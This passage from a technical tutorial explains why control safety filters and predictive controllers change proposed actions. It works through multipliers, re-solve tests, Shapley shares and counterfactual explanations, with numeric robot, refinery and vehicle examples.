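Under a fully strict ranking, the filter solves one program per level. For the robot between the wall and the vehicle, suppose the wall limit comes first, the vehicle's requirement second and closeness to the proposal last. The filter first confirms that some speed satisfies the wall limit. It then finds the smallest violation of the vehicle's requirement that the wall limit allows, which is 1 metre per second. Finally, it picks the speed closest to the proposal that preserves both results. Only a speed of 1 metre per second does, so the filter would return it for any proposal.

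The wall row has multipliers from two programs. In the second program, its multiplier is 1, because each unit of extra room at the wall would reduce the violation of the vehicle's requirement by one unit. In the last program, its multiplier relates to the size of the correction, and for a proposal of 2 it can be any number from 1 upwards, because the earlier results allow only one speed. The two multipliers can't be compared directly, because each scales with its own program's objective. A strict ranking also provides no way to convert between levels, since no reduction in the correction can justify any extra violation.

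Putting all the levels into one program with a large penalty does not make the multipliers comparable. Falsone and colleagues show that, for any given state, the action stops changing once the penalty is large enough, even if the rows conflict. Of the actions that minimise the total violation, it is the one that best meets the original objective. But the multipliers keep growing with the penalty. If the wall row is hard and the vehicle row has a linear penalty of 10, their multipliers for a proposal of 2 are 11 and 10. With a penalty of 1,000, the robot still moves at 1 metre per second, but the multipliers are 1,001 and 1,000, so almost all of the wall's multiplier comes from the designer's penalty.

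ERCOT ranks constraints by penalty in its day-ahead market. Penalties range from $300,000 per megawatt-hour for the lowest-voltage lines under a hypothetical failure to $1,050,000 for the highest-voltage lines without one, and a mismatch between supply and demand costs $5,000,000. ERCOT sets them this high so that violations should not occur. But the ranking is not strict. If preventing 1 megawatt of overload on a highest-voltage line meant accepting 4 megawatts on a lowest-voltage one, the hourly penalty would be $1,050,000 for overloading the first line and $1,200,000 for overloading the second, so the program would overload the first, even though it ranks higher.

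## Constraints that bind in the predicted future

So far, every row has restricted the action at the current step. Model predictive control (MPC) plans a sequence of actions over a fixed number of future steps, called the horizon. At each step, the controller measures the state, uses a model to predict where a plan would take the system, finds the best plan that meets the constraints, and applies only its first action. A limit that the system is predicted to reach several seconds from now can therefore change the current action, even when every current reading is well within its limits.

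### A limit three steps ahead

Suppose a robot on a straight track starts at position 0. Its controller proposes three moves of 1 metre each, but the robot's position after the third move may be at most 2. A filter that penalises every deviation equally solves

minimise ½(u₁ − 1)² + ½(u₂ − 1)² + ½(u₃ − 1)² subject to u₁ + u₂ + u₃ ≤ 2.

The third optimality condition gives 1 − λ for each move. The moves must add up to 2, so λ is 1/3 and each move is 2/3. If the same limit also applies after the first and second moves, the plan looks like this:

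| Step | Planned move | Planned position | Slack | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 |

The filter shortens the first move by a third of a metre while the robot still has 2 metres of free track. A faithful explanation has to name step 3, when three moves of 1 metre would have taken the robot to position 3, which is 1 metre past the limit. The filter splits the reduction evenly across the three moves because the objective weights them equally.

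Some solvers treat the predicted positions as extra variables and link them to the moves with equations. Each equation then has its own multiplier, which is also 1/3 here. These multipliers carry the effect of the step-3 limit back to the earlier moves. A log of every nonzero multiplier would therefore appear to show four causes, although the step-3 limit is the only one.

In a linear model, the next state is Φx + Γu, where x is the current state and u is the action. In a limit c·x ≤ d at step k, the first action has the coefficient cᵀΦ^(k−1)Γ. On the track, Φ and Γ are both 1, so all three moves have the same coefficient. In a room that loses half its extra warmth at each step, Φ is ½, so in a temperature limit at step 3, the first heating action has a quarter of the third's coefficient.

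If the limit is a fixed wall, the binding row moves with the plan. After the first move, the robot has 1.33 metres left, and the filter plans three moves of 0.44 metres. The binding row is again third in the plan but now refers to step 4 of the run, so an explanation needs to give the actual time as well as the position in the plan. With a steady proposal, this filter never lets the robot cover more than a third of the remaining distance in one move. A one-step barrier row with a rate of 1/3 per step would produce the same motion, but its explanation would be that the robot was moving too fast for its current distance from the wall.

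### Filters that protect only the next move

A predictive safety filter uses the same kind of forecast as MPC, but only to check a proposed action and correct it if necessary. Wabersich and colleagues describe a filter that looks for a backup plan that starts with the proposed action, satisfies every constraint over the horizon and ends in a set of states where the system can remain safe indefinitely. If such a plan exists, the action passes unchanged. If not, the filter makes the smallest change to the action that allows one. The system never has to follow the rest of the backup plan, whereas an ordinary MPC plan should ideally match what the system goes on to do.

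On the track, the objective is now only ½(u₁ − 1)². If the later moves can be as small as zero, the filter leaves the first move at 1 and all the multipliers are zero. The solver might return the plan (1, 0.5, 0.5), which leaves no slack at step 3, or (1, 0, 0), which leaves a slack of 1. Both are optimal because the objective ignores later moves, so the slack of a future row may be unrelated to the intervention.

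Now suppose that the robot cannot slow down so quickly, and its second and third moves must each be at least 0.6. They then cover at least 1.2 metres, so the first move can be at most 0.8. Write λ for the multiplier of the step-3 limit, and ν₂ and ν₃ for those of the two lower bounds. The third optimality condition, applied to each move in turn, gives

0.8 − 1 + λ = 0, λ − ν₂ = 0 and λ − ν₃ = 0,

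so all three multipliers are 0.2.

Only the step-3 limit pushes on the first move. The lower bounds push on the later moves, where they cancel the push from the limit. An engineer who looked only at pushes on the applied action would therefore leave the lower bounds out of the explanation, although reducing either one to 0.4 would have let the first move through unchanged. A better explanation would be that even at its slowest, the robot would have covered 1.2 metres in the next two moves, so a first move of more than 0.8 would have taken it past the limit at step 3.

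With the same lower bounds, the filter that penalises every deviation would still choose three moves of 2/3. The lower bounds would be slack, so their multipliers would be zero. The two filters would slow the same robot for different reasons, so an explanation should include which deviations the objective penalises.

Penalising only the first deviation can also make the robot's motion abrupt. If the later moves can be zero and the controller keeps proposing 1, the filter passes the first two moves and then cuts the third to zero. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2023) describes this problem and a related one called chattering, in which the controller repeatedly pushes towards a limit and the filter pushes back each time. The paper's filter penalises deviations over several steps and so intervenes earlier. On a small drone, penalising ten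 steps instead of one reduced the average oscillation near the limit from 16.3 to 3.6 centimetres.

To penalise later deviations, the filter has to predict what the controller will propose. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues do this by simulating the controller on the filter's model. The explanation then depends on proposals that the controller has not yet made. If the controller would in fact have proposed moves of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the robot would have stopped exactly at the limit and the first move would have needed no correction.

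### Stopping room and smoothing on a wheeled loader

*A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader* (Roullier, Chevet et al., 2026) compares three predictive filters for a 23-tonne construction vehicle that bends in the middle. In a simulation with several obstacles, the filter that penalised only the first deviation began to chatter after 27 seconds, and the loader never got past the first obstacle. A filter that penalised deviations over the whole horizon got the loader past all the obstacles, but it averaged 3.6 metres from its reference position. A third filter also penalised predicted departures from the intended path and reduced this average to 1.49 metres. On the real machine, it kept the loader's side about half a metre or more from the walls of narrow corridors.

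The last state in each plan must leave the loader enough room to stop. A loader travelling steadily at 2 metres per second needs about 3.3 metres by the paper's formula, plus an allowance for the swing of its joint. This requirement can bind at the end of the plan, 3.75 seconds ahead, even when the first commands are safe. The explanation would then be that the loader might not be able to stop in time at that point. Each obstacle's radius also includes a margin for prediction errors, so the binding limit lies some distance from the obstacle.

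The loader's filter can also change a command when no constraint binds, because its objective penalises abrupt changes between commands. Suppose the previous move on the track was 0, and the filter penalises a change from that move as heavily as a departure from the proposal. For a single proposed move of 1, it would choose 0.5 even on an empty track. All the multipliers would be zero, so an explanation should report this smoothing separately. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues consider such penalties unsuitable for most safety filters, because they interfere with controllers that are already safe.

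If the program has no solution at some step, the loader applies the next command from its last valid plan. The constraints that shaped this command belong to the earlier program that produced the plan, so an engineer would need the multipliers from that earlier step.

### Shadow prices in a refinery

Refineries have used predictive controllers for decades, and their engineers face a similar problem in explaining what the controllers do. In *Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers with Steady-State Optimizers*, Elnawawi, Siang and colleagues describe the usual two-stage design. The first stage solves a linear program to find the most profitable targets at which the plant could settle, and the second plans the moves to reach them. The controller adjusts manipulated variables, such as steam flow, to keep controlled variables, such as product purity,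 within limits. The first stage applies its limits to the predicted settled values, so a temperature limit can bind while the current temperature is still well below it.

One controller at the Burnaby Refinery in Canada has 64 controlled variables and 44 variables that it either manipulates or measures as disturbances. Siang and O'Connor (2025) write in *Explainable LP-MPC* that staff often search large tables to find out why the controller is taking an action such as cutting the feed rate, and may switch it off entirely if they cannot find a satisfactory answer. Their method identifies which manipulated variable is mainly responsible for holding each controlled variable at its limit.

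The program minimises cᵀΔm, where Δm lists the changes in the manipulated variables and c their costs per unit. The gain matrix G converts these changes into the eventual changes in the controlled variables, GΔm. The best solution normally lies at a corner of the allowed region, where the number of controlled variables at their limits equals the number of manipulated variables still free to move. Keeping only the rows of G for those controlled variables and the columns for those manipulated variables gives a square matrix.

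At such a corner, the cost of each free manipulated variable equals the sum of the shadow prices of the limits it affects, weighted by its gains. In symbols, c = Gᵀλ, which gives

λᵀ = cᵀG⁻¹.

Each shadow price is therefore a sum with one term for each free manipulated variable:

λⱼ = c₁[G⁻¹]₁ⱼ + c₂[G⁻¹]₂ⱼ + …

The entry [G⁻¹]ᵢⱼ is how far manipulated variable i must move to shift controlled variable j by one unit while the other binding variables stay at their limits. Multiplying it by the cost cᵢ gives variable i's contribution to the price of constraint j. These contributions add up to the price, so they divide it among several manipulated variables, whereas the pushes in the earlier examples divided one correction among several constraints.

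Siang and O'Connor's small example has two manipulated variables, M1 and M2, with costs of 12.5 and 0.1. The controlled variable C1 is at its upper limit, and C2 is at its lower limit. A third controlled variable cannot reach its limits and has no effect. By their convention, the shadow price of an upper limit is negative.

| | C1, upper limit | C2, lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse gain, M1 | −6.509 | 0.0814 |
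| Inverse gain, M2 | 251.4 | 9.357 |
| Contribution of M1 | −81.37 | 1.02 |
| Contribution of M2 | 25.14 | 0.94 |
| Shadow price | −56.2 | 1.95 |

Raising C1's upper limit by 0.1 illustrates the first column. M1 falls by 0.65, which reduces the cost by 8.14, and M2 rises by 25.1, which increases it by 2.51. The net reduction is about 5.62, or 56.2 per unit increase in the limit. The shadow price alone would not show that the changes in M1 and M2 have opposite effects on the cost.

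### Pairing each limit with one variable

The method next assigns one manipulated variable to each limit. It first adjusts the signs so that a negative number always means that loosening the limit brings a saving, which changes only the C2 column. It then divides each column by the size of its most negative entry, which removes the units and gives the best candidate variable for each limit a score of −1.

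| | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | −1 | −1 |
| M2 | 0.309 | −0.92 |

M1 is the better match for both limits, but each variable can be paired with only one limit. An assignment algorithm picks the pairing with the lowest total and excludes any pair with a contribution of zero. Pairing M1 with C1 and M2 with C2 gives −1.92, while the alternative gives −0.69, so the algorithm picks the first. The result is easy to read, but it doesn't show that M2 accounts for only 48% of C2's shadow price and M1 accounts for the rest.

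The pairing can also change while the targets stay the same. Suppose M2's cost changes from 0.1 to −0.1, so raising M2 now earns money. The shadow prices become −106.5 and 0.08. Their signs have not changed, so the same corner is still optimal and the plant settles at the same targets. But M2 now contributes to C1's price in the same direction as M1, and against C2's. The original pairing scores −0.08 and the alternative −1.31, so the method now pairs M1 with C2 and M2 with C1. Siang and O'Connor acknowledge that pairings can change in this way. A pairing therefore depends partly on costs, and an engineer should not read it as a description of the plant's physics.

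The identity also requires the solution to be feasible and non-degenerate. If more limits meet at the corner than there are free manipulated variables, the matrix is not square and several sets of shadow prices may fit, as with the doorway row. When M2's cost falls to about −0.109, C2's shadow price is zero and every point along one edge of the allowed region is equally good, so a small change in cost can move the targets a long way. Changing the cost from −0.10 to −0.11 moves the optimal change in M2 from about −77 to about 429. The filtered action of the one-step quadratic program would not jump like this when a weight changes slightly, because that program's objective is strictly convex.

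Siang and O'Connor also applied the method to 200 days of data from an industrial controller with 30 manipulated and 63 controlled variables, computing pairings for every minute. For each manipulated variable, three pairings accounted for more than 99% of those observed. One variable was paired with the same upper limit 99.4% of the time, and another was at its own lower limit 96.5% of the time. A pairing that occurred 0.001% of the time, about three minutes in total, would stand out as worth investigating. Their proposed display marks current pairings in green if they match the controller's intended design and in yellow if they do not.

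On controllers with up to 65 variables of each kind, they found that this scaling gave the pairings that most consistently made engineering sense. But they write that there is no accepted ground truth for the pairings, and they report no test with operators. Unlike the shadow-price identity, which is exact under its assumptions, the pairings are supported mostly by the judgement of the engineers who developed them.

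A simpler method is already in use at another refinery. *Steady-State Optimality Analysis of MPC Controllers* (Vargan, Puk and colleagues, 2024) ranks the binding limits of a cracking unit, which turns heavy oil into lighter products, by their multipliers. Engineers can use the ranking to decide which limits to restore after operators have temporarily tightened them. Re-solving the program with each tightened limit restored gave the same order throughout 48 hours of data. However, two of the three multipliers in the paper's detailed example were exactly 9,999.0, which suggests that they reflected a penalty for breaking soft limits more than the plant's economics. *Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (2026) also combines multipliers with re-solve checks, for a greenhouse, a building and a chemical plant.

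### Plans that are best only among their neighbours

A predictive safety filter with linear dynamics and linear constraints is still a quadratic program, as *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) explains. Nonlinear dynamics generally make the program nonconvex. Several plans can then satisfy the optimality conditions, some clearly worse than others.

Suppose a robot wants to pass 0.2 metres to the left of an obstacle's centre but must stay at least 1 metre away on either side. With y as its position to the left, the program is

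minimise ½(y − 0.2)² subject to y² ≥ 1.

Passing on the left at y = 1 has an objective value of 0.32 (lower is better) and a multiplier of 0.4, while passing on the right at y = −1 has an objective value of 0.72 and a multiplier of 0.6. Both plans satisfy all the optimality conditions, and each is better than any allowed plan close to it. A solver that starts its search on the right may therefore return the worse plan, along with a valid multiplier. That multiplier helps explain why the robot did not pass closer on the right, but not why it went right instead of left.

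*Imitation Learning of Avoidance Modes for Efficient Multimodal Model Predictive Control* (Lee, Lee and Yoon, 2026) handles this problem by solving a separate program for each combination of sides, so four obstacles require 16 programs. The controller compares their costs but keeps its previous choice if the difference is small. For example, if the previous choice has a cost of 11 and the best alternative has a cost of 10, the controller keeps the previous choice. To explain why it took a particular side, an engineer would need both costs and the previous choice, which the chosen plan's multipliers don't include.

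A faster version uses a neural network to suggest the sides and solves at most two programs. It succeeded in 90 of 100 simulated runs, compared with 97 for the full search. If the network never suggests a combination, the controller may have no objective value for it, and an engineer could not tell whether that combination would have been better.

The solver's output may not satisfy the optimality conditions, because the controllers in these simulations can accept a plan when its constraint errors are below 0.05, without checking that the forces balance. The pushes calculated from such a plan's multipliers may not add up to the actual correction, so an engineer should calculate the remaining imbalance before using the pushes as an explanation.

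Another approach is to train a simpler model to imitate the controller, then explain that model. *ExAMPC* (Allamaa, Patrinos and Son, 2025) does this for automated parking and racing, with methods that either estimate how much each input affects a prediction or fit a readable formula. This can reveal broad patterns in a complicated controller's behaviour. But the explanation describes the simpler model, which may differ from the controller at the step in question, and it does not identify the binding constraints.

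### Forecasts that change before the next step

Even a correct explanation of a plan may describe events that never happen. In one of Lee and colleagues' simulations, the vehicle first planned to pass an obstacle on the right, then switched to the left when a second obstacle entered the optimization program. The explanation of the first plan was accurate at the time, although the vehicle never carried out that plan.

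The same can happen with a linear model. Suppose the filter limits the track to position 2 because it predicts that a person will be standing just beyond that point at step 3. It shortens the first move to 2/3, and then the person walks away. The filter passes the next two moves unchanged, and the robot ends at position 2.67. Someone watching a recording later would see the robot slow down for no apparent reason and then drive past the limit. The explanation would need to include the prediction and when the filter made it: "At the first step, the filter predicted that a person would be beyond position 2 at step 3."

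## Testing an explanation by solving the problem again

"The wall limit was the reason" can mean that the filter would have chosen a different action if its program had not contained the wall row. An engineer can check this by removing the row and solving the program again, which is the re-solve test. The statement can also mean that the robot would have hit the wall, or come too close to it, if it had carried out the proposed action. Checking this requires predicting how the robot and everything around it would have moved.

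Whether removing a constraint changes the action and whether the proposed action would have caused harm are separate questions. If a sensor reports a wall that does not exist, removing the wall's constraint changes the action, but the proposed action would have done no harm. If the program contains two identical constraints for a real wall, removing one changes nothing, although the proposed action could have led to a collision. *Hierarchical Causal Abduction* describes a system that tests both, re-solving the program for the first question and simulating for the second.

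### Whether harm would have followed

Suppose again that the wall is 3 metres away, the robot must stay at least 1 metre from it, and the controller proposes a forward speed of 2 metres per second. If the filter had allowed that speed for one 0.1-second step, the robot would have come 0.2 metres closer, and the filter could still have slowed it at the next step. If the filter had stayed off and the controller had kept proposing the same speed, the robot would have reached the minimum distance after 1 second and the wall after 1.5 seconds. Any claim that the filter prevented a collision therefore has to include how long the proposed action would have continued.

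Control papers usually demonstrate a safety filter by switching it off for a whole run. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) simulates several filtered runs and one unfiltered run over 8 seconds. The filtered runs all stay outside a forbidden ellipse, and the unfiltered run enters it. This is good evidence that the filter was needed from the unfiltered run's starting point, but it can't show which individual corrections were needed.

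Car makers face the same question with automatic emergency braking, which the European Union has required in newly registered cars since July 2024. Betschinske and Peters (2025), in *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle*, found three definitions of a "required" intervention in the literature: the driver would expect it, the measured risk is high enough, or a collision would have happened without it. They adopted the third and ran a simplified braking system on drone recordings of real traffic. The system would have braked 358 times, and 250 of these cases had recordings long enough to evaluate.

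A recording can't show what would have happened if the driver had not braked, so Betschinske and Peters assumed that other road users move as they did in the recording. They also assumed that the car follows its recorded path but keeps the acceleration it had when the system predicted the collision, as if the driver had not noticed the danger. These assumptions are reasonable over the system's five-second horizon, but they affect the answer. For example, the method counts a pedestrian as hit even if the pedestrian would have jumped clear of a car that did not brake.

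Betschinske and Peters also describe a mistake people make when labeling such recordings by hand. Labelers may approve of braking for an object that did not exist, because the scene looks dangerous for another reason. In that case the braking was useful, but an explanation that it prevented a collision with the detected object would be false.

If the simulation is random, one run is not enough. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) estimates whether a skilled and attentive human driver would fail to prevent a given collision. It repeats each random simulation between 7 and 100 times. With a threshold of one half and a 1% error rate, at least seven runs are needed to decide whether the collision probability is above or below the threshold, because seven collisions in a row would have a probability of only 0.008 if each had a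 probability of one half.

### Removing one row at a time

The re-solve test needs no assumptions about the world. The original robot's proposal was (2, 1), and the filtered action was (1, 0.5). Solving again without the wall row gives (1.25, 0.25), and solving without the person row gives (1, 1). Removing the side-speed row changes nothing. This supports the multiplier-based explanation that the wall and the person limited the robot's motion and the side-speed limit did not.

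It also provides another way to compare the two rows, by how far the action moves when each one is gone.

| Measure | Wall | Person | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | 0.5 | 0.5 | How fast would the cost of the correction fall if this limit loosened slightly? |
| Length of the push | 0.5 | 0.71 | How large was this row's part of the correction? |
| Change in the action on removal | 0.35 | 0.5 | How far would the action have moved without this row? |
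| Shapley share of the cost | 0.281 | 0.344 | How much cost does this row add, averaged over every order of adding the rows? |

The multipliers are equal, while the other measures rank the person first. The second and third lines are also in the same proportion, as they always are when exactly two rows bind and removing either one leaves only the other binding. The change on removal is then the length of the removed row's push times the sine of the angle between the two rows' directions. That angle is 45 degrees for the wall and the person, so a push of length 0.5 gives a change of 0.5 × 0.71 = 0.35. With three or more binding rows, each row has its own angle to the rest, so push length and change on removal can rank the rows differently.

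An engineer can often predict the result of the test without running it. If the other binding rows stay binding and no new row becomes binding, removing a row lowers the optimal objective value by λ²/(2d), where d is the row's diagonal entry in (AH⁻¹Aᵀ)⁻¹. Here d is 2 for the wall and 1 for the person, so the predicted reductions are 0.0625 and 0.125, which match the results of solving the program again.

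These two reductions add up to 0.1875, but the objective value of the whole correction is 0.625. When one row is removed, the other contributes more to the correction, so each row looks less important than it was. Removing rows one at a time therefore doesn't divide the objective value between them.

### Shapley shares

Shapley shares do divide the whole cost. They come from the theory of cooperative games, where they split a group's earnings among its members. For a safety filter, write C(S) for the cost of the correction when the filter enforces only the rows in the set S. Row i's share is

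φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [C(S ∪ {i}) − C(S)],

where n is the number of rows and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out row i. This is the same as adding the rows one by one in every possible order and averaging how much row i raises the cost.

For the robot, the objective value is 0.5 with only the wall row, 0.5625 with only the person row, and 0.625 with both. The wall row raises it by 0.5 if it is added first and by 0.0625 if it is added second, for an average of 0.281. The person row raises it by 0.5625 if first and 0.125 if second, for an average of 0.344. The side-speed row never raises it, so its share is zero.

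*Explaining the "Why"* (2026) lists four properties that, taken together, only this method of division has. The shares add up to the total, a member that never contributes gets nothing, members that always contribute equally get equal shares, and a member's share in the sum of two games is the sum of its shares in each game.

For a safety filter, the Shapley shares of the cost also can't be negative, because adding a row never lowers the cost. In the earlier example with a motor limit, splitting the cost by multipliers gave 118% to the person row and −18% to the motor limit. The cost is 0.0625 with only the person row, zero with only the motor limit, and 0.085 with both. The Shapley shares are 87% for the person row and 13% for the motor limit, which an operator would find easier to interpret.

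The method can also credit a row that had no effect. For the earlier proposal (3, 0), only the wall row mattered. Enforcing only the person row would have given an objective value of 0.5625, and the person row gets credit for that amount in the half of the orders where it comes first. Its Shapley share is therefore 0.281, or 14% of the total objective value of 2. Saying that the person limit caused 14% of this correction would not be faithful, because removing that limit does not change the action.

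Splitting a requirement into several rows changes the shares too. If the program lists the wall row twice, the two copies get 0.177 each, or 0.354 together, and the person's share falls to 0.271. The wall now ranks first, although the filter still returns the same action for each proposal as before. Engineers should therefore group rows by physical requirement before calculating the shares, but the result still depends on how they define the groups.

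*Efficient Shapley Performance Attribution for Least-Squares Regression* (2023) notes that the computation needed to find the shares generally grows exponentially with the number of members. Ten groups of rows require at most 1,024 solves, while 30 would require more than a billion.

### When removing any one row changes nothing

With the doorway row, 2u_x + u_y ≤ 2.5, back in the program, we can't identify a cause for the correction by removing one row at a time, as the ranges of the multipliers already implied. The table shows the filtered action for the proposal (2, 1) after removing different sets of rows.

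| Rows removed | Filtered action | Changed? |
|---|---|---|
| Any one row | (1, 0.5) | no |
| Wall and person | (1, 0.5) | no |
| Wall and doorway | (1.25, 0.25) | yes |
| Person and doorway | (1, 1) | yes |
| All three | (2, 1) | yes |

If all three rows were removed, however, the filter would not have corrected the action. Philosophers call this overdetermination. A door with two locks stays shut when someone opens only one of them, but it would be wrong to conclude that neither lock was keeping it shut.

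The first repair is to remove sets of rows. The action changes only if the removed set includes at least one row from every set sufficient to produce the correction. For this proposal, the minimal sufficient sets are the doorway alone and the wall with the person, so the removed set must include the doorway and at least one of the other two. A faithful explanation from this test would be: "Without the wall and doorway limits, the robot would have moved at (1.25, 0.25), but removing either limit alone would have made no difference."

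There can be too many sets to test. The robot-arm filter with 1,358 rows takes just under two milliseconds to solve, so solving it again without each possible pair of rows would take about half an hour. But whether the action changes depends only on which binding rows are removed, although the new action may also depend on the non-binding rows. If six rows bind, there are only 63 sets to remove, and testing them all would take about an eighth of a second.

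Some filters also have a firm limit on how long each solve can take. For programs with one safety row and a range for each input, Autenrieb and colleagues give an exact method that needs at most as many passes as there are inputs if the proposed action is within the ranges. For actions outside the ranges, another method needs at most twice as many steps as there are inputs. They also give an exact condition for when an allowed action exists.

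The second repair is to tighten each row instead of removing it, which takes only one solve per row. Lowering each limit by 0.1 in turn gives (0.9, 0.6) for the wall, (1, 0.4) for the person and (0.96, 0.48) for the doorway, so the test now detects all three.

Tightening can also pick out rows that did not contribute to the correction, because it changes the action even when a row is only weakly active, as the person row was for the proposal (2, 0.5). The change in the objective value separates these rows from those that could have contributed. Lowering the wall limit by 0.01 for the proposal (2, 1) raises the objective value by 0.0051, while lowering the person limit by 0.01 for the proposal (2, 0.5) raises it by 0.00005.

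### Asking why the filter did not do something else

People often ask why a system did not do what they expected. *Exploiting Constraint Reasoning to Build Graphical Explanations for Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2025) answers such questions about project schedules by turning them into extra constraints. An "enforce" constraint requires something missing from the optimal solution, and a "veto" constraint forbids something in it. The explanation must show why the best solution under these constraints is worse than the original. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026) applies the same approach to questions such as why a course plan does not put a particular subject in semester 4.

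An operator might also ask why the robot did not keep its sideways speed of 1 metre per second. An engineer can add the row u_y ≥ 1 and solve again. The solution is (0.5, 1), with an objective value of 1.125 instead of 0.625. The robot could have kept its sideways speed, but only by reducing its forward speed so much that the total correction would have been larger.

This method keeps the safety limits fixed and changes the action. A counterfactual explanation instead changes the limits or other inputs as little as possible until the program produces the desired result. Kurtz, Birbil and den Hertog (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Linear Optimization*, define three kinds:

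- *Weak*: after the change, at least one optimal solution has the desired property.
- *Strong*: after the change, every optimal solution has it.
- *Relative*: after the change, some allowed solution has it and costs no more than a chosen multiple of the original optimum.

The weak and strong kinds differ only if several solutions tie for the optimum. A safety filter with a strictly convex objective has only one optimal action, so the two kinds are the same.

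Suppose the operator asks what would have had to differ for the whole proposal (2, 1) to pass. A proposed action passes exactly when it satisfies every row, so the answer needs no search. The wall limit would have had to rise from 1 to 2 and the person limit from 1.5 to 3. With a rate setting α of 0.5 per second, the wall would have had to be 5 metres away instead of 3 to raise its limit to 2. Doubling α would have had the same effect, so the engineer has to decide which inputs the explanation may change. An operator can probably change the distance but not α.

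This answer can include limits that did not cause the intervention. For the proposal (3, 0), it would include the person limit as well as the wall limit, because if the engineer removed only the wall row, the person row would then block the proposal.

A partial request takes more work. Suppose the operator wants to know what would have let the robot move forwards at 1.5 metres per second, and only the wall and person limits may change. Raising the wall limit to 1.5 makes the action (1.5, 0) available with an objective value of 0.625, the same as before, so this change is a valid relative explanation with a multiple of 1. But the filter would choose (1.25, 0.25) instead, because its objective value is only 0.5625. The smallest weak explanation raises both limits by 0.5, after which the filter chooses (1.5, 0.5).

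Checking a weak explanation requires solving the problem twice, with and without the desired property as an extra requirement. The explanation is valid if the two optimal objective values are equal. With only the wall limit raised, the values are 0.625 and 0.5625, so the explanation fails. With both limits raised, both values are 0.25, so the explanation is valid.

### How hard counterfactual explanations are to compute

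Kurtz and colleagues tested all three kinds on a small diet problem, which looks for the cheapest food that meets nutritional requirements. One supplier sold nothing and wanted to know which price cuts would lead to sales of at least 100 grams of beans and 250 grams of rice. The relative explanation cut the price of wheat from 500 to 29.1, and the program then bought only wheat from that supplier. The weak explanation cut the price of beans from 1,434 to 150 and rice from 1,336 to 75. This produced a tie, and the solver still chose the other supplier's wheat. The search for a strong explanation found nothing in two hours.

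On a full-sized diet problem, relative explanations took a fraction of a second to compute. Weak explanations took up to about a minute when only prices could change, and reached the one-hour limit when nutritional contents could change too. Strong explanations were often impossible to verify, partly because a smallest change may not exist. Kurtz and colleagues give the example of minimising x when ax = a and x cannot be negative. If a is zero, the answer is x = 0, but any positive a, however small, makes it 1.

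Relative explanations also worked well on NETLIB, a standard collection of linear programs. A convex version of the search, with a slightly different measure of change, always finished within the 30-minute limit. It took about 5 seconds on average for the largest problems, compared with between 95 and 203 seconds for the direct version. Relative explanations are the easiest kind to compute, but they may not describe what the optimiser would do.

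Controllers that make discrete choices, such as whether to pass an obstacle on the left or the right, are even harder to explain. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems*, Engelhardt, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) prove that finding a weak or strong explanation for an integer program is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, even if only one constraint may change. This is one level above ordinary integer programming in the polynomial hierarchy, and even checking a candidate explanation requires solving integer programs.

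They ran 960 tests on knapsack problems, which involve choosing items by weight and cost, with 10 to 40 items and weights that could change by up to 5%. Their method found the best explanation in 668 tests and reported that none existed in 250. The other 42 tests hit the ten-hour limit. On 44 route-planning problems with one changeable constraint, the method found 22 explanations in an average of 15 seconds. In five of those 22, no change was needed because an equally good route already had the desired property.

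*Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations in Integer Optimization* (Goerigk, Kurtz and Merten, 2026) describes a faster method that allows several constraints to change. It tries random changes, checks each one with two solves, and trains a decision tree to predict which changes work. With 50 samples per round, the sampling step found an explanation for 88.6% of the 10-item knapsack problems, but the 30-item problems needed about 750 samples for comparable coverage. The explanations are valid but may not be the smallest. For a one-step filter, an operator can answer most questions with much less computation by solving the quadratic program again with chosen changes.

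### Inferring the constraint from outside

All of these tests require access to the program. *Inverse Safety Filtering* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies what an outsider can learn without that access, in the case of robots that work together without communicating. One robot may know about an obstacle that its partner can't see. The partner observes the first robot's state, proposed action and filtered action, and works backwards through the optimality conditions to find the obstacle.

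Suppose a robot starts at position 0 and proposes to move 3 metres forwards in one step, but its filter allows only 2. The observer knows that the obstacle is a circle of radius 1 metre, and that the barrier function h is the squared distance to its centre minus the squared radius. The observer also knows that the filter lets h fall by at most half in one step. The correction points backwards, so the obstacle must be straight ahead. If its centre is t metres from the robot's new position, it was t + 2 metres away before the move. Because the constraint binds,

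t² − 1 = ½[(t + 2)² − 1],

which simplifies to t² − 4t − 5 = 0. The only positive solution is t = 5, so the centre is at position 7.

The answer depends on what the observer already knows. An observer who wrongly believed that h may fall by at most 40% in one step would infer from the same observation that t = 7 and the obstacle is at position 9. Each obstacle, with its own rate setting, explains the correction perfectly, so a single observation can't distinguish them.

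Nguyen and colleagues prove that one observation is enough to identify the unknown parameters locally under three conditions. The constraint must have a positive multiplier, the robot must be able to move in enough independent directions, and the barrier's slope must change with each unknown parameter. For barriers like the one in the example, the identified parameters are also globally unique. If the filter made no correction, the observer learns almost nothing, because the obstacle could be anywhere that would have left the proposal unchanged.

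Uniqueness also requires that only one constraint caused the correction. An outsider who saw the original robot change (2, 1) to (1, 0.5), and assumed a single linear row and equal weights on both directions, would infer the limit 2u_x + u_y ≤ 2.5. This is the doorway row, and it accounts for the correction, but the original example has no doorway. The wall and the person caused the correction.

Nguyen and colleagues face this problem when a robot must avoid an obstacle and also keep a set distance from its partner. If both constraints bind, the equations leave one degree of freedom. Their method chooses among the possible answers by penalising distance from an initial guess. They prove that the calculation converges under certain conditions, but not that it converges to the real obstacle. In a test with both constraints active, the method found the obstacle from most initial guesses.

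They also ran 100 simulated trials with two robots and two or three randomly placed obstacles. The alternative inference method searched for an obstacle position that would make the filter reproduce the observed action.

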